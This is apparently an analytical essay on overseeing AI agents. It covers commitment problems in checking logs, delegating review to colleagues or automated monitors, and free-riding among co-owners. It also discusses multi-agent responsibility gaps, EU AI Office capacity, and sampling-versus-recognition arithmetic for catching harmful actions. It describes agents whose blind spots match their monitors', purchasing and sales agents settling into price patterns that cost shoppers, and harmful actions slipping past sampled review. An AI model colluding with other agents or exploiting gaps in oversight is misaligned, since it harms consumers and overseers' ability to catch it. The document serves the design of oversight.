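Many overseers intend to check and then don't. Suppose a manager trusts an employee to work hard. Once the work is done, checking it takes time and will probably reveal nothing, so she is tempted to skip it. An employee who foresees this has less reason to work hard. The manager would be better off if she could commit to checking, but a promise to do something tedious and apparently pointless is not very believable.

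Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, showed that hiring a supervisor can help even if the supervisor has the same means of checking as the manager. A supervisor lets the manager fine-tune incentives and commit to pay arrangements that she could not credibly offer alone. If the supervisor and the employee collude, the benefit is smaller but does not disappear. Olivella (1995), in *Information Structures and the Delegation of Monitoring*, found that the manager's problem can persist even when checking is free, if checks sometimes wrongly accuse a diligent worker, and that a third party can then solve it completely.

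Both results concern people who respond to pay and to the risk of getting caught, so they are only a loose guide to AI. But an engineer who has promised to read her agent's logs every day faces the same temptation as the manager. If she hands the logs to a colleague whose job is to read them and who has no project of her own to return to, or to an automated reviewer that runs on every action until someone turns it off, she has to resist the temptation only once, when she sets up the arrangement.

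Blind spots shared by an AI agent and its reviewer can do the same damage as collusion among people. Kolt considered AI monitors promising but warned that they could make people trust agents more, so that any failure would do wider damage.

### When many people share the risk

The free-rider problem returns when several people share responsibility for an agent. Suppose an investigation would be worth $280 to the owners of a business and would take $100 of one person's time. A sole owner would do it, but ten equal owners would gain only $28 each, so none would do it alone.

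Having more owners can sometimes improve oversight. Aghion and Tirole pointed out that many monitors can do better than one if each can easily do a little checking but would find it very hard to do more. If ten owners each take a quick look that has a 10% chance of revealing a problem, the chance that at least one finds it is about 65%. This works only if a quick look is useful and every owner takes one.

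Responsibility is harder to assign when agents from different organizations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three settings. An insurer that runs all the agents in its claims process can change or stop the whole system. Companies that send agents to a shared marketplace can stop only their own and must rely on common rules for the rest. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. Failures can arise from the interaction between agents, where no single organization can control them.

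Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent settle into a pattern that adds 50 cents to the price of a product. A million shoppers together lose $500,000. Each company's records show an agent completing ordinary sales, and neither company has a strong reason to look further if it can pass the cost on. The loss is spread thinly across the shoppers, and most will never know that agents set the price, whereas electricity customers who want an advocate know which commission the advocate should appear before.

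Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which several parties each control part of a system and none has a complete view of the risk or responsibility for it. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to companies that provide models, build them into systems or use those systems. But an outside company that makes a tool for agents may fit none of these categories, which leaves much of the coordination to private contracts.

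A public regulator could take the wider view, though it may have less authority in practice than in law. Under the Act, authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, examine source code. The EU's AI Office, which has similar powers over the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, had 125 employees in six units in late 2025. Two of those units dealt with the rules for agents. Its senior technical staff earned $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

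The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies report before they release a product, but an agent's risks change when a customer later gives it new tools or permissions. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that regulators monitor how agents behave in use, and that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already have to provide. Pooling would help with failures that are visible only across several companies' records, but someone would still need the time and skill to compare them.

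### Aims, attention and recognition

More attention changes only how often an overseer checks on an AI agent. It does not affect whether the agent's aims differ from the overseer's, or whether a check would reveal the difference.

Suppose that 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful. The overseer examines a random 10% of the actions before they take effect and recognizes a quarter of the harmful ones she sees. On average, she stops 0.5 harmful actions and 19.5 get through. If she examined all 1,000, she would stop five and 15 would get through. If better training or clearer instructions instead halved the number of harmful actions, fewer than ten would get through even if she still examined only 10%.

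Better recognition does little if the overseer rarely looks. If she examined only 10% of the 20 harmful actions but recognized every one she examined, she would stop two. If she examined and recognized all 20, she would stop them all. Where to spend money therefore depends on which of the three is weakest. OpenAI's staff saw warnings in time but did not stop the agents, so looking more often might have changed little by itself.

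An overseer can safely check an agent less often if its aims are close to hers, but she usually has to check its actions to find out whether they are. A small sample may be weaker evidence than she thinks. If 2% of the agent's actions are harmful and she recognizes only a quarter of those, she has a 61% chance of reading 100 random actions and finding nothing wrong. If she recognized every harmful action, that chance would fall to 13%, and a clean sample would be much better grounds for trusting the agent.
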